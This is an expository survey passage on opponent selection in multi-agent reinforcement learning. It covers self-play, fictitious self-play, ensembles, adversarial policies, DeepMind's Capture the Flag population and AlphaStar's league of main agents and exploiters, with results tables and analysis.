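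The obvious opponent is the newest version of the other agent. When Bansal and colleagues tried this in Run to Goal, one ant pulled ahead early and the other never recovered. An agent that loses every game gets the same penalty whatever it does, so it has little to learn from. The researchers therefore saved old versions and drew the opponent for each game at random. If v is the number of the latest version, they drew uniformly from the versions between

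δv and v

where δ is a number from 0 to 1. With δ = 1 the agent always meets the newest version, with δ = 0.5 it meets the newer half of the history, and with δ = 0 it meets all of it. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls this δ-uniform self-play. Its two extremes are ordinary self-play and fictitious self-play, in which an agent learns to beat the average of all past opponents.

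Bansal and colleagues trained four Sumo agents for each body, one per value of δ, and then played them against each other. The tables give the percentage of games that the agent in each row won against the agent in each column. Some games were draws, so two opponents' win percentages may not add up to 100.

| Humanoid, trained against | Newest only | Newest fifth | Newest half | Whole history | Average |
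|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest only | – | 26 | 13 | 37 | 25 |
| Newest fifth | 46 | – | 22 | 52 | 40 |
| Newest half | 59 | 58 | – | 73 | 63 |
| Whole history | 55 | 36 | 16 | – | 35 |

| Ant, trained against | Newest only | Newest fifth | Newest half | Whole history | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest only | – | 37 | 35 | 29 | 34 |
| Newest fifth | 36 | – | 38 | 33 | 36 |
| Newest half | 36 | 39 | – | 33 | 36 |
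| Whole history | 51 | 49 | 49 | – | 50 |

Agents that trained only against the newest version won least often, though among the ants the margin was only two points. The best window of past opponents depended on the body. Bansal and colleagues suggest that an ant moving at random is still a difficult opponent in a small ring, while a humanoid moving at random falls over within a few steps, so its opponent learns nothing. Each setting had only one agent, and different random starting points often led to different behaviour, so some of these differences may be luck.

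Forgetting is a more likely cause of the Sumo results, because an agent that only has to beat its present self can lose the ability to beat an earlier one. The runaway lead in Run to Goal can't explain them, since in Sumo a single policy played copies of itself and neither side could fall behind.

Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues (2020), in *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework*, looked for forgetting in a game of ten rounds of rock-paper-scissors. They saved 100 versions of each agent during training and played them all against each other. The agent that trained against its newest self kept cycling, and its later versions beat some earlier ones and lost to others. The agent trained with δ = 0.5 beat versions inside the window but lost to those just outside it. Each version beat most of its predecessors only when the agent trained against its whole history.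 The results for each method come from one training run, which the researchers describe as typical.

Uniform sampling from the whole history favours old versions because they have been available for longer. Suppose the agent saves one version and plays one game per round. After N rounds, it has played version e about ln(N/e) times on average. After 1,000 rounds, that is 4.6 games against version 10 and 0.7 against version 500. With δ = 0.5, it plays each version about 1.4 times on average before that version leaves the window. Hernandez and colleagues worried that so many games against early, often random versions would bias the agent, so they tried a rule that favours recent ones, but the cycles came back.

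Training against past opponents is useful in games like rock-paper-scissors, where an old strategy can still beat a new one, but it wastes time in games where old versions are merely weak. In *Efficient Competitive Self-Play Policy Optimization*, Zhong, Zhou and Peng (2020) compared training against the newest version of an agent, the best so far, and a random past one in a simple football game on a grid. Agents learned most slowly with random past opponents, and none of the three rules produced an agent that could beat a hand-written player after 32,000 games.

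Recent results also differ by game. In *RoboStriker*, Yin, Cao and colleagues (2026) found that in simulated boxing between humanoid robots, an agent trained by fictitious self-play beat one trained by ordinary self-play about 62 per cent of the time, though they averaged over only 20 bouts. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) reports the opposite for a card game. Against the hardest of three scripted players, an agent trained with its current self won 43.5 per cent of games, and one trained with saved versions of itself won 40.6 per cent. The agent trained with its current self also did slightly better against the other two scripted players. These comparisons are more independent than those in boxing or Sumo, because the scripted players did not come from either training method.

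Sampling past opponents is still common in simulated wrestling. *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) runs 4,096 games in parallel, split into ten groups, and the agent faces one frozen past opponent in each group. Other systems, including the one for StarCraft II, choose past opponents by how much the agent can still learn from them.

### Several policies and a changing arena

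All past versions of an agent descend from the same random starting point, so they may share habits. Bansal and colleagues noticed that agents trained for a long time did well against their usual type of opponent but worse against agents from other training runs. They therefore trained three policies together and drew the opponent in each game from the past and present versions of all three. They relied on different starting weights to make the policies differ.

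To test this, they played the best of the three policies against the best of three policies trained separately by self-play. This comparison is fairer than one with a single self-play agent, because each side's policy was the best of three. The humanoid from the shared pool won clearly more often, while the two ants were about equal. Bansal and colleagues suspect that ants behave much the same in every run, in which case a pool of three contains little more variety than a single ant.

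They also varied the arena, which is ordinary domain randomisation. A kicker that always found the ball in the same place learned to kick only from there. If the positions of the ball and both players varied widely from the start of training, the kicker never learned to kick. The researchers solved this by starting with little variation and gradually adding more, which worked in all four games. Too much variety in the arena thus hindered learning early in training, much as a humanoid gains little from opponents that can't yet stand.

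Bansal and colleagues also tested a Sumo humanoid without an opponent, pushing it with simulated gusts of wind, which it had never experienced. Under the weakest gusts it stayed up for 372 time steps on average, compared with 179 for a humanoid trained alone to walk. Under the strongest gusts, the averages were 123 and 95. Wrestling probably taught it to keep its balance when shoved. But the test can't show that the variety of opponents was responsible, because the other humanoid had learned to walk forward rather than hold its ground, and the test did not compare wrestlers trained against more and less varied opponents.

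### Ensembles of sub-policies

Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, trained agents that each had K separate sub-policies and picked one at random at the start of every episode. The agents were discs that moved around a flat world with a few landmarks. Each sub-policy learned from its own store of experience and was trained to do well on average against the sub-policies its rival might pick. With K = 3 on both sides, there were nine possible pairings. Members of a team all used the same policy in an episode, so the design varied opponents more than teammates.

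Lowe and colleagues tested three games in which a team, or in one case a single agent, faced an adversary. In keep-away, the agent tried to reach a target landmark while the adversary tried to push it away and occupy the target. In physical deception, two agents knew which landmark was the target and tried to mislead an adversary that did not. In predator-prey, four slow predators chased a faster adversary. They used K = 2 for predator-prey and K = 3 for the other two games, and averaged the results over 1,000 trials.

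| Game and measure | No ensembles | Adversary only | Team only | Both sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-away: frames the adversary spends at the target | 7.94 | 8.35 | 7.74 | 8.11 |
| Physical deception: frames the adversary spends at the target | 4.25 | 5.55 | 4.10 | 4.44 |
| Predator-prey: times the predators touch the adversary | 0.201 | 0.125 | 0.211 | 0.17 |

An ensemble helped whichever side had it, but the gains varied widely. Against a team with a single policy, an ensemble gave the adversary 5 per cent more time at the target in keep-away and 31 per cent more in physical deception, and reduced the number of touches in predator-prey by 38 per cent. Against a single-policy adversary, an ensemble improved the team's result by only 3 to 5 per cent. Lowe and colleagues generally used three training runs per game, or ten for physical deception, so gains this small could be due to chance.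 The larger gains are more convincing, and they come from matches between agents that had trained separately.

Ensembles also take a lot of computation to train. *Robust Opponent Modeling via Adversarial Ensemble Reinforcement Learning in Asymmetric Imperfect-Information Games* (2019) notes that every sub-policy has to learn against its rivals' entire ensembles, and that earlier work gave no method for choosing ensemble size.

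The benefit did not carry over to unfamiliar teammates. Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018), in *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, used another of Lowe's games, in which three agents must cover three landmarks. With the standard training method, each agent developed a favourite landmark. In one run, the third agent went to landmark 3 in 99 per cent of successful episodes. The researchers then replaced its teammates with two simple agents that each went straight to a fixed landmark. The group covered all three landmarks 78 per cent of the time when the simple agents left landmark 3 free, but at most 5 per cent of the time when they left one of the others free.

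Training with ensembles improved the results with familiar teammates, but agents still did worse with new ones. A likely reason is that the sub-policies learned together and could all settle on the same division of landmarks, as in population play. Matiisen and colleagues got better results with a simpler change. They shuffled the order of the agents in every episode, so that an agent could no longer assume that the teammate in a given position would go to a given landmark. The success rate was then about the same with new teammates as with familiar ones. Like the shuffled levers in other-play, this removed the convention without additional partners.

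### Opponents from outside the family

The Sumo tables and Lowe's results compare agents with the same bodies, similar networks and nearly the same training. They show that an agent can cope with the kinds of opponent this training produces, but they include no humans and no opponents that learned differently.

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) tested the agents that Bansal and colleagues had released, which had trained against random past versions for at least 680 million time steps. They froze each agent and trained a new opponent to beat it, for just 20 million steps. In You Shall Not Pass, the new blocker won 86 per cent of games, compared with 47 per cent for the original one. It never stood up, but lay on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched. When Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's position from the runner,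 the runner won 99 per cent of games against it, which shows that it had been losing because of how it reacted to what it saw. Hiding the position also made the runner do worse against the original blocker.

Unfamiliar behaviour alone was not enough to cause this. Opponents that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1 per cent of games in Sumo and You Shall Not Pass, although they won 30 to 50 per cent in Kick and Defend. Training against past versions may have helped, since an agent's earliest versions also flail about. Most of these agents were robust to odd opponents, but not to opponents trained to exploit their weaknesses. Training the runner further against the new blocker reduced the blocker's win rate to about 10 per cent. Gleave and colleagues then repeated the attack and got another blocker that won at least as often as the first had, this time by tripping the runner.

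*Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (Czempin and Gleave, 2022) tested whether a larger set of opponents would help. Despite the title, the method trains an agent against a population but leaves out the step of population based training that replaces worse agents with copies of better ones. The opponents differed only in their random starting weights. In Laser Tag, where two players try to hit each other with a beam of light, a new attacker needed almost twice as much training to beat an agent trained with 80 opponents as to beat a self-play agent. But the agent trained with 80 opponents took about 80 times as much computing to train as the self-play agent, and attackers that kept learning still beat it on average.

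In the other game, Simple Push, one player has to work out from its opponent's movements which of two landmarks is the target. Training with two opponents made the agent clearly more robust than self-play did, and training with 16 did not improve it further. Czempin and Gleave think this is because Simple Push allows only a few broad strategies, whereas Laser Tag can be played in many more ways.

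## Capture the Flag: a population of thirty agents at human level

Capture the Flag is a team game, so an agent has to cope with unfamiliar teammates as well as unfamiliar opponents. In 2018 DeepMind reported that thirty agents trained together had learned to play it better than experienced human players, and could also play on the same team as people. Training also varied the maps and adjusted the agents' rewards through a process of selection, so it is hard to say how much of the success came from having varied partners.

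### The game and the population

*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) used a modified version of Quake III Arena, a first-person shooting game from 1999. Each team has a base with a flag. To score, a player touches the other team's flag, carries it home, and runs into its own flag, which must be in place. Players can tag opponents with a beam. A tagged player drops any flag it is carrying and reappears at its own base after a delay. The team with more captures after five minutes wins.

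The agents, called FTW for "For The Win", trained in teams of two. Each agent sees a small picture from its own viewpoint 15 times a second and picks one of 540 combinations of turning, moving, jumping and tagging. It can't see what its teammate sees or send messages, and it learns only from its own experience.

Every game took place on a randomly chosen map. The indoor maps were mazes generated afresh for each game, while the outdoor maps came from a set of 1,000 hilly landscapes, ten of which the researchers kept for testing. Wojciech Czarnecki told reporters that the changing maps forced the agents to find general solutions because they "cannot just memorise a sequence of actions", according to an article carried by NDTV.

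The partners varied too. For each game, the system picked one agent at random and drew three others from the remaining 29, favouring those of similar skill. If the first agent would beat a candidate with probability q, the candidate's weight in the draw was

exp(−(q − ½)² / 2σ²), with σ = 1/6

An evenly matched candidate had a weight of 1. A candidate that the first agent would beat two times in three had a weight of 0.61, and a candidate it was certain to beat had a weight of 0.01. This made one-sided games like those between the Run to Goal ants unlikely. The four agents then split into two teams at random, so an agent's teammate in one game could be its opponent in the next. Each agent played about 450,000 games, or roughly four years of continuous play.

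### Two tiers of learning

A five-minute game lasts 4,500 time steps, and the result comes only at the end. The agents also discounted future rewards by 1 per cent per step, as is common in reinforcement learning, so a reward 30 seconds away counted for about 1 per cent of an immediate one. A reward for winning therefore carried almost no weight for most of the game.

The usual remedy is reward shaping, in which the designer adds rewards for useful intermediate steps. Quake III Arena has a points system that can provide these rewards. A player gets 6 points for capturing a flag, 5 when a teammate captures one, 2 for tagging an opponent who has the flag, and 1 for picking up a flag, returning one or tagging anyone else. But an agent that maximises points does not necessarily win games, since it might, for instance, keep tagging opponents and neglect the flag.

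Jaderberg and colleagues therefore let each agent have its own rewards, and split the learning into two tiers. Let w_p(ρ_t) be the reward that agent p assigns to whatever game event ρ_t happens at step t. The inner tier is ordinary reinforcement learning, which adjusts the agent's policy to maximise

the expected sum of 0.99^t × w_p(ρ_t) over the game

The outer tier adjusts the rewards w_p themselves, along with settings such as the learning rate, to maximise

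the probability that agent p's team wins

with teammates, opponents and maps drawn as in training.

The outer tier used population-based training. From time to time, the system took two agents from the population and estimated from their past results how a team of two copies of one would do against two copies of the other. If one was clearly weaker, it copied the other's network, rewards and settings. Each copied reward or setting then had a 5 per cent chance of changing by a fifth, up or down. The agent had to play at least 1,000 more games before its rewards and settings could change again, so that it had time to learn with the new ones.

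DeepMind's description of the agents as learning only from whether their team won each match slightly understates the guidance they had. The researchers decided in advance which of 13 kinds of event were good and which were bad. Capturing a flag started with a positive reward, for example, and being tagged with a negative one. Only the sizes of the rewards were random at first, and selection changed them during training. Early on, the agents got a large reward for picking up the opponents' flag. Later this reward shrank, while the reward for tagging opponents and the penalty for letting them capture a flag both doubled.

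FTW also had an unusual network, in which one part updated at every step and another only every 5 to 19 steps, or about once a second at the slowest. The two parts shared an external memory. The slow part predicted what the fast part would do next, which encouraged longer, more consistent sequences of actions.

### Playing with and against people

The researchers tested the agents with 40 people who had experience of first-person games. Each person practised twice against the game's built-in scripted bots, which don't learn. They then played seven games in randomly mixed teams, on maps that neither the people nor the agents had seen. The participants didn't know which of the other players were agents, and they couldn't talk to each other. On average, a team of two people captured 16 fewer flags per game than a team of two agents.

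The results also gave every player an Elo rating, which is a skill score computed from wins and losses and comparable only within one pool of players. In chess, the difference between two ratings determines each side's chance of winning. For Capture the Flag, Jaderberg and colleagues added up the ratings of the players on each team. If D is the blue team's total minus the red team's, then

chance that blue wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

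Synced's *DeepMind AI Reaches Human-Level Performance in Quake III Arena* (2019) gives ratings of 1600 for the agents, 1300 for strong human players (the top fifth) and 1050 for average ones. A lead of 300 points per player gives a team of two a lead of 600, so by this formula two agents would beat two strong humans 97 per cent of the time.

Other published figures look much less one-sided. An article in The Verge, quoted by Slashdot, put the chance of winning at 74 per cent for teams of agents, 52 per cent for strong human players and 43 per cent for average ones. These are presumably averages over a whole tournament, in which agents often played against other agents and people often had an agent as a teammate.

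People beat a team of two agents only when they had an agent as a teammate, and then they won 5 per cent of the time. The formula predicts 4 per cent for an average player paired with an agent and 15 per cent for a strong player, or about 6 per cent overall. So the agents contributed roughly their usual skill when they played with strangers, which many self-play agents fail to do in cooperative games. But the result gives no evidence that they adjusted to the particular person. Adding up ratings also ignores how well two teammates suit each other, which a test of cooperation should measure. The best evidence on this is a survey in which the participants rated the agents as more collaborative than the human players.

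Part of the agents' advantage came from faster reactions and more accurate shooting. They tried to tag a newly visible opponent after 258 milliseconds on average, compared with 559 for people, and 80 per cent of their shots hit, compared with 48 per cent, though people were better at long range. When the researchers discarded some of the agents' hits to bring their accuracy down to a human level, the agents still won about 90 per cent of games against a team of scripted bots. *Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019) describes a stricter test for the version of the work published in Science, in which the researchers trained new agents that saw everything 267 milliseconds late. These agents were still clearly better than people, with strong players winning 21 per cent of games against them and intermediate players 12 per cent. The ratings imply that strong players would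 win only about 3 per cent of games against the original agents, so fast reactions had probably helped a good deal, although the two figures for strong players come from different kinds of measurement.

Seven games give a person little time to look for weaknesses, so the researchers asked two professional games testers to play as a team against a fixed pair of the original agents, talking as much as they liked. On one complicated map that the agents had not trained on, the testers won consistently after six hours. They worked out which routes the agents preferred, drew maps, and timed their own runs to avoid those routes. When the map changed with every game, the testers won only 25 per cent of games and drew 6 per cent after twelve hours of practice. IEEE Spectrum noted that DeepMind reported the defeat on the fixed map only in a supplementary document.

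The agents had predictable habits, and opponents who could study the agents found a way to exploit those habits, as the trained blocker did in simulated wrestling. The habits remained when the map changed but were harder for opponents to learn and use, so some of the agents' robustness in the second test came from the test conditions.

### What the population contributed

Jaderberg and colleagues compared FTW with four simpler versions in an ablation, an experiment that removes one component of a system to see what it contributed. They also tried most of the versions on "fetch", a game without opponents in which two copies of the same agent collect as many flags as they can on unfamiliar indoor maps. None of the versions in the table had trained on fetch.

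| Version | Training partners | Rewards | Population-based training | Flags per game of fetch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | Copies of itself | Final result only | No | – |
| Self-play with shaped rewards | Copies of itself | Quake's points | No | 9 |
| Population with shaped rewards | Other members of the population | Quake's points | Yes, of settings | 14 |
| FTW without its two timescales | Other members of the population | Each agent's own | Yes, of settings and rewards | 23 |
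| FTW | Other members of the population | Each agent's own | Yes, of settings and rewards | 37 |

Agents trained with plain self-play learned nothing and stayed at a rating of about 500, the level of an agent that moves at random. Self-play with shaped rewards did far better, but levelled off below the strong human players. FTW overtook average human players after about 100,000 games and strong ones after about 180,000, and finished close to 1600.

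Plain self-play failed because its only reward came at the end of the game, so the gap between 500 and 1600 is not simply the difference between self-play and a population, although it is sometimes read that way. The researchers did not test a population with the same reward, which might have failed too. Giving the self-play agent Quake's points got it most of the way to human level without any new partners.

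The comparison between self-play with shaped rewards and the population with shaped rewards comes closest to isolating the effect of partners. Both used the same network, learning rule and points. In self-play, copies of a single policy filled all four places in every game, whereas the population filled them with four different members. However, only the population used population-based training, so only it benefited from tuned settings and selection. It also had thirty learners, which made it more likely that one would do well by luck, and the others could then copy it. (Chaabouni and colleagues allowed for this in their language experiments.) The gap between the two versions therefore combines the effects of different partners, better settings, selection and more computing.

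The fetch scores suggest that the partners were not the whole explanation. In fetch, a self-play agent's teammate is a copy of itself, as it was in every training game, so learning to cope with strangers should have made little difference. The population version still collected 14 flags, compared with 9 for the self-play version. It seems to have been better at basic skills such as finding its way around a maze, which could easily come from a better learning rate. The next two changes in the table, evolved rewards and then the new network, each raised the score by a similar proportion, about 60 per cent, without changing how the system chose partners.

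Two experiments would have helped to separate these effects. In one, thirty agents would copy and tune each other as before, but each would play only with copies of itself. In the other, a self-play agent would start with the rewards and settings that FTW ended up with. If the agents in either experiment had played nearly as well as FTW, that would have suggested that varied partners mattered little.

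Jaderberg and colleagues also used a population because, they argued, self-play can be unstable and a variety of players stabilises learning. This is plausible, given how the Run to Goal ants and the rock-paper-scissors agents behaved when they trained only against their newest rivals. But the ablations don't isolate the effect of variety, because better settings also make learning more stable.

The tests with people don't settle the question either. The 40 participants played only with or against each other, the bots, FTW, and the version of FTW without its two timescales. Both of these agents had trained with the population, so no person was ever on a team with a self-play agent. Self-play agents did play in tournaments that randomly mixed agents and bots, but their lower ratings could reflect either poor cooperation with unfamiliar teammates or weaker play.

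### How varied were the thirty agents?

The agents started with different random weights, settings and rewards, and each learned from its own games. Replacing weaker agents with copies of stronger ones made the population less diverse. According to IEEE Spectrum, an agent could specialise a bit, but only until the system replaced it with a stronger one.

The preprint gives the threshold for copying as a win probability of 70 per cent. If this means that the stronger agent needed a 70 per cent chance of winning, a lead of 74 Elo points per player was enough. IEEE Spectrum describes a different rule, in which the weaker agent's chance of winning had to be less than 70 per cent of the stronger one's, and under that rule 31 points would be enough. Both margins are small compared with the 250 points that separated strong human players from average ones, and a 250-point gap between two agents would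 not have lasted long. An agent that tried an unusual style could lose it by copying a stronger agent before the style had time to improve its results.

Copies can also distort the ratings that decide which agents get copied. In a non-transitive game, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, an agent's rating rises if the pool contains many copies of the agent it beats. Selection may then favour an agent because it does well against the most common style, even if it loses to a rarer one. It is unknown whether this happened in Capture the Flag, but Jaderberg and colleagues list the difficulty of keeping a population diverse as a limitation of their method. They also did not measure how differently the thirty agents played at any one time.

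The researchers measured how the agents' play changed during training. They cut games into two-second pieces and had a program sort these into 32 kinds of behaviour. Early in training, agents waited in the opponents' base for the flag to reappear. Halfway through, they often followed their teammates, but this habit mostly disappeared as they learned to divide the work. Towards the end, they spent more time defending their own base. So an agent met quite different partners over its lifetime, even if those it met at any one time were similar.

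FTW made less use of this variety than it could have. Unlike the games in simulated wrestling, its training games used only agents from the current population, so a style was lost once no current agent played that way. This may have affected how well the agents played with people. The agents' behaviour was most similar to that of humans after 200,000 games, less than halfway through training and shortly after they had overtaken the strong human players. From then on, the agents practised with partners that were less and less like the people they would meet in the tournament. Adding a few saved agents from the middle of training would have been an easy way to keep more human-like teammates in the population.

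Finally, random maps may account for some of the generalisation that people credit to varied partners. All the versions in the table trained on random maps, so the maps can't explain why one version beat another, but they may explain why the agents coped with strangers at all. On a fixed map, two teammates can settle on a private arrangement in which one always takes the left corridor and the other guards a particular door. That arrangement doesn't carry over to a new maze, so each agent has to look at where its teammate is and what it is doing. Even a copy of the agent then behaves differently from one game to the next. FTW's network had a unit that was active only when the teammate was holding the flag, which suggests that the agent was keeping track of its teammate. This explanation also fits the grid game of Jha and colleagues, where varied grids helped more than varied partners. Jaderberg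 and colleagues never trained agents with many partners on one map, or with one partner on many maps. McKee and colleagues later varied the two separately, in a much simpler grid version of the game.

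## StarCraft II: a league of opponents

All thirty agents in Capture the Flag aimed to win. In 2019 DeepMind presented AlphaStar, a system for the strategy game StarCraft II. Nine of AlphaStar's twelve learning agents had the narrower job of looking for weaknesses in the other agents, if necessary with tactics that would fail against anyone else. DeepMind chose this design because StarCraft II is non-transitive, meaning that strategies beat each other in cycles, and self-play can go round such a cycle for ever.

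### Training in circles

Rock-paper-scissors is the simplest non-transitive game. Suppose the first version of an agent plays rock, and each new version trains only to beat the one before. The second version plays paper, the third plays scissors, and the fourth plays rock again. Each version wins every game against the one before, so training seems to go perfectly, but the fourth version is no better than the first. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) illustrates the same problem with three StarCraft units, each with its own strengths and weaknesses.

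An agent that trains against its whole history, by fictitious self-play, instead plays rock once, paper twice, and then repeats a cycle of three scissors, three rocks and three papers (if it switches whenever two moves are equally good). Each move's share of the history approaches a third. This mixture is the game's Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. In two-player zero-sum games, the mixture that fictitious play produces always converges to an equilibrium. However, only the mixture of all the versions is safe, because the newest version still plays a single move and loses to anyone who knows which.

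### Choosing the mixture

Equal weights are just one way to combine past opponents. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) describes a general method, Policy-Space Response Oracles (PSRO). Each player starts with one policy that moves at random. The method plays all the policies found so far against each other, enters the average results in a table, and uses the table to compute a mixture of policies for each player. It then trains a new policy for each player against opponents drawn from the other player's mixture, adds the new policies to the table, and repeats the process.

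The result depends on how the method computes the mixture. If all the weight goes to the newest policy, training can cycle as before. Equal weights give fictitious play. If the mixture is an equilibrium of the table, PSRO becomes an older method called double oracle. In rock-paper-scissors, double oracle might start with rock and add paper. Paper beats rock, so the method then trains against paper and adds scissors. The equilibrium is now a third of each, and nothing beats it, so the method stops. By then it has added every strategy in the game, and in the worst case it must do so in much larger games too.

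Another drawback of training against an equilibrium is that the new policy may not have learned what to do in situations that equilibrium play never reaches, but that a weaker or more unusual opponent might well lead it into. Lanctot and colleagues therefore gave every policy in the table a minimum share of the games.

They tested a faster version, which trains a fixed number of levels in parallel, on three small laser tag maps. Two agents from separate training runs earned 34 to 72 per cent less reward than two that had learned together, depending on the map. With PSRO's mixtures, the loss was 5.5 to 15 per cent. On the map with the largest loss, five levels did almost as well as ten, while three did clearly worse. Separate training barely reduced reward in a game where agents only gathered apples, presumably because they had no need to coordinate.

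### How many opponents a game requires

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) argue in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that the strategies in games people enjoy form the shape of a spinning top when arranged from weakest to strongest, with equally strong strategies of different styles side by side. The bottom is narrow because there are few ways to lose to everyone. The middle is wide, with many styles that beat each other in cycles. The top is narrow again because style matters less among very strong players.

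In a simplified model, strategies fall into layers. Every strategy beats all those in lower layers, so cycles occur only within a layer. Suppose a population contains a whole layer and a new agent beats every member. The agent can't come from a lower layer, since it would have lost, or from the same layer, since it would have had to beat itself. It must come from a higher layer, so training has made real progress. A population is large enough if it has as many members as the layer it has reached, or as the widest layer if it is still below that. Above the widest layer, the layers shrink, so stronger agents need fewer opponents. The model helps to explain why populations work, but engineers can't use it to decide how large to make one, because counting the strategies in a layer would require working through the whole game.

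Czarnecki and colleagues tested the idea on small board games, such as Connect Four and Go on a 3×3 board, with about 1,000 agents of varying strength for each game. They started with a population of the weakest agents and repeatedly replaced the oldest member with the weakest agent that beat the population on average. Small populations cycled, but populations above a critical size reached the best strategies in almost every game. No population was large enough in an artificial game made up entirely of cycles, and a single agent was enough in a game with no cycles.

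Their StarCraft data also had the expected shape, but this is weaker evidence because the data came from AlphaStar's own league. Later agents had trained to beat the earlier ones, which had never trained to defend against them, so the early agents look like players who lose on purpose. Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that the shape may reflect the training rather than the game. Records of human games avoid this problem. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) reports many cycles among players rated 1300 to 1700 and suggests that this may be one reason people get stuck at that level. *JiangJun* (2023) reports a similar pattern in over 10,000 games of Chinese chess, with most cycles at middle skill levels.

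The number of cycles in a game is a poor guide to how many opponents an agent needs. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies, but no one would use these strategies. Each player first encodes a serial number in the positions of its stones, and the two numbers then determine which player resigns. An agent that starts by imitating competent humans never has to face such opponents, and it also starts closer to the narrow top.

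### Main agents and exploiters

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build bases and armies, and try to destroy each other's buildings. Each picks one of three races, Protoss, Terran or Zerg, which have different units and buildings. Players can see only what is near their own units, so they must send scouts to find out what the opponent is building. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) trained one network per race to imitate people, using 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22 per cent. Every agent in AlphaStar's league started from one of these networks.

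The league contained agents that were still learning and a growing collection of frozen copies of them. The learning agents were of three types. Main agents trained to beat every player in the league, main exploiters trained to beat the current main agents, and league exploiters looked for strategies that no player in the league could beat.

| Type | Opponents | When the league saves a copy | When the agent returns to its starting point |
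|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent (one per race) | 50% all saved players; 35% current main agents; 15% saved main agents it can no longer beat and saved main exploiters | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
| Main exploiter (one per race) | Current main agents, and also their earlier versions if it wins less than 20% of games | When it beats all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | Every time |
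| League exploiter (two per race) | All saved players | When it beats every saved player in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | One time in four |

The step counts are the default settings in DI-engine's *Source code for ding.league.starcraft_player*, an open-source version of the league. Each AlphaStar agent learned from about 50,000 steps per second, so 2 billion steps took about eleven hours.

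Exploiters could specialise because they didn't need to defend against every opponent. A surprise attack that worked only against the current main agents still gave those agents good practice, even though it was useless as a general strategy. After each reset, an exploiter started from human-like play and could find a different weakness. Main agents kept what they had learned and had to cope with all the saved exploiters as well as the new ones. DeepMind compares exploiters to friends who help a player improve by exposing flaws instead of trying to win against everyone.

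### Matchmaking

To avoid wasting games on weak past versions, AlphaStar used prioritised fictitious self-play, which takes the agent's results into account. If x_B is the agent's win rate against saved player B, the chance of drawing B is

f(x_B) / Σ f(x_C)

where the sum runs over all candidates C. The usual choice of f is a power of (1 − x), which favours the opponents that beat the agent most often. DI-engine uses the square. The alternative, f = x(1 − x), favours opponents of similar strength, as matchmaking did in Capture the Flag. AlphaStar used it for main exploiters and for main agents that were struggling.

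With three candidates, the rules divide the games as follows:

| Rule | Opponent beaten 90% of the time | Opponent beaten 50% of the time | Opponent beaten 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| f = (1 − x)² | 1% | 28% | 71% |
| f = x(1 − x) | 18% | 50% | 32% |

The difference is greater in a large league. Suppose a main agent beats 899 saved players 95 per cent of the time but beats the last, an exploiter, only 20 per cent of the time. With equal shares, it meets that exploiter once in 900 games. Learning to beat the exploiter 95 per cent of the time would raise its average win rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so training barely rewards the improvement. With the squared rule, the exploiter accounts for 22 per cent of its games. The rule therefore pushes the agent to improve its worst result rather than its average. Vinyals and colleagues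 consider the worst result more important in a game with many cycles.

### What the exploiters contributed

The league trained for 44 days and saved almost 900 players. The three main agents then played under anonymous accounts on Battle.net, the game's official online service. They reached Grandmaster level, the top division, with all three races. Their ratings were higher than those of 99.8 per cent of ranked human players, compared with 84 per cent for the networks that only imitated people. In the final test, the main agents won 61 of 90 games.

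Vinyals and colleagues ran ablations on one map with one race, Protoss, for about a twentieth as many steps as the full run. They gave the agents Elo ratings against a fixed pool of test opponents. A league of main agents alone reached 1540. Adding main exploiters raised the main agents' rating to 1693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1824. A second measure, which compares whole leagues when each uses its best mixture of players, rose from 6 to 35 to 62 per cent across the same three leagues.

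These gains are good evidence that targeted opponents helped, though they may overstate the benefit. The test pool included 20 early league exploiters from the full run, and only the largest league had trained against opponents of that type. Exploiters also need their own processors, and *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* notes that they greatly increase the cost of training. The ablation doesn't show how well the main agents would have done with those processors instead.

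Vinyals and colleagues also compared ways to choose opponents in a league without exploiters. The last column gives the agent's win rate against whichever of its past versions was hardest to beat, averaged over training.

| Opponents | Elo | Worst win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| All past players equally | 1143 | 69% |
| Past players, with priority for the hardest | 1273 | 70% |
| Current agents only (self-play) | 1519 | 46% |
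| Half self-play, half past players with priority | 1540 | 71% |

Self-play reached nearly the same Elo as the mixed scheme, and both scored far higher than training only against past players. But the self-play agent usually had at least one earlier version that beat it in most of their games. Elo averages over many opponents, so it can hide this kind of forgetting. Training against past players prevented most of it, and self-play made learning faster.

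The saved players also show that the league's variety came mostly from exploiters. Vinyals and colleagues counted trios in which each player beat the next at least 70 per cent of the time, as in rock-paper-scissors. About 3,000,000 of these cycles included an exploiter, and only about 200 consisted entirely of main agents. Exploiters were more numerous, but that explains little of the difference. If main agents made up just under a third of the saved players, as their saving schedule implies, trios with an exploiter outnumbered trios of main agents by about 30 to 1, but among cycles the ratio was about 15,000 to 1. The main agents mostly just got better, with newer ones consistently beating older ones, so a league that saved only main agents would have had few distinct styles among its many players.

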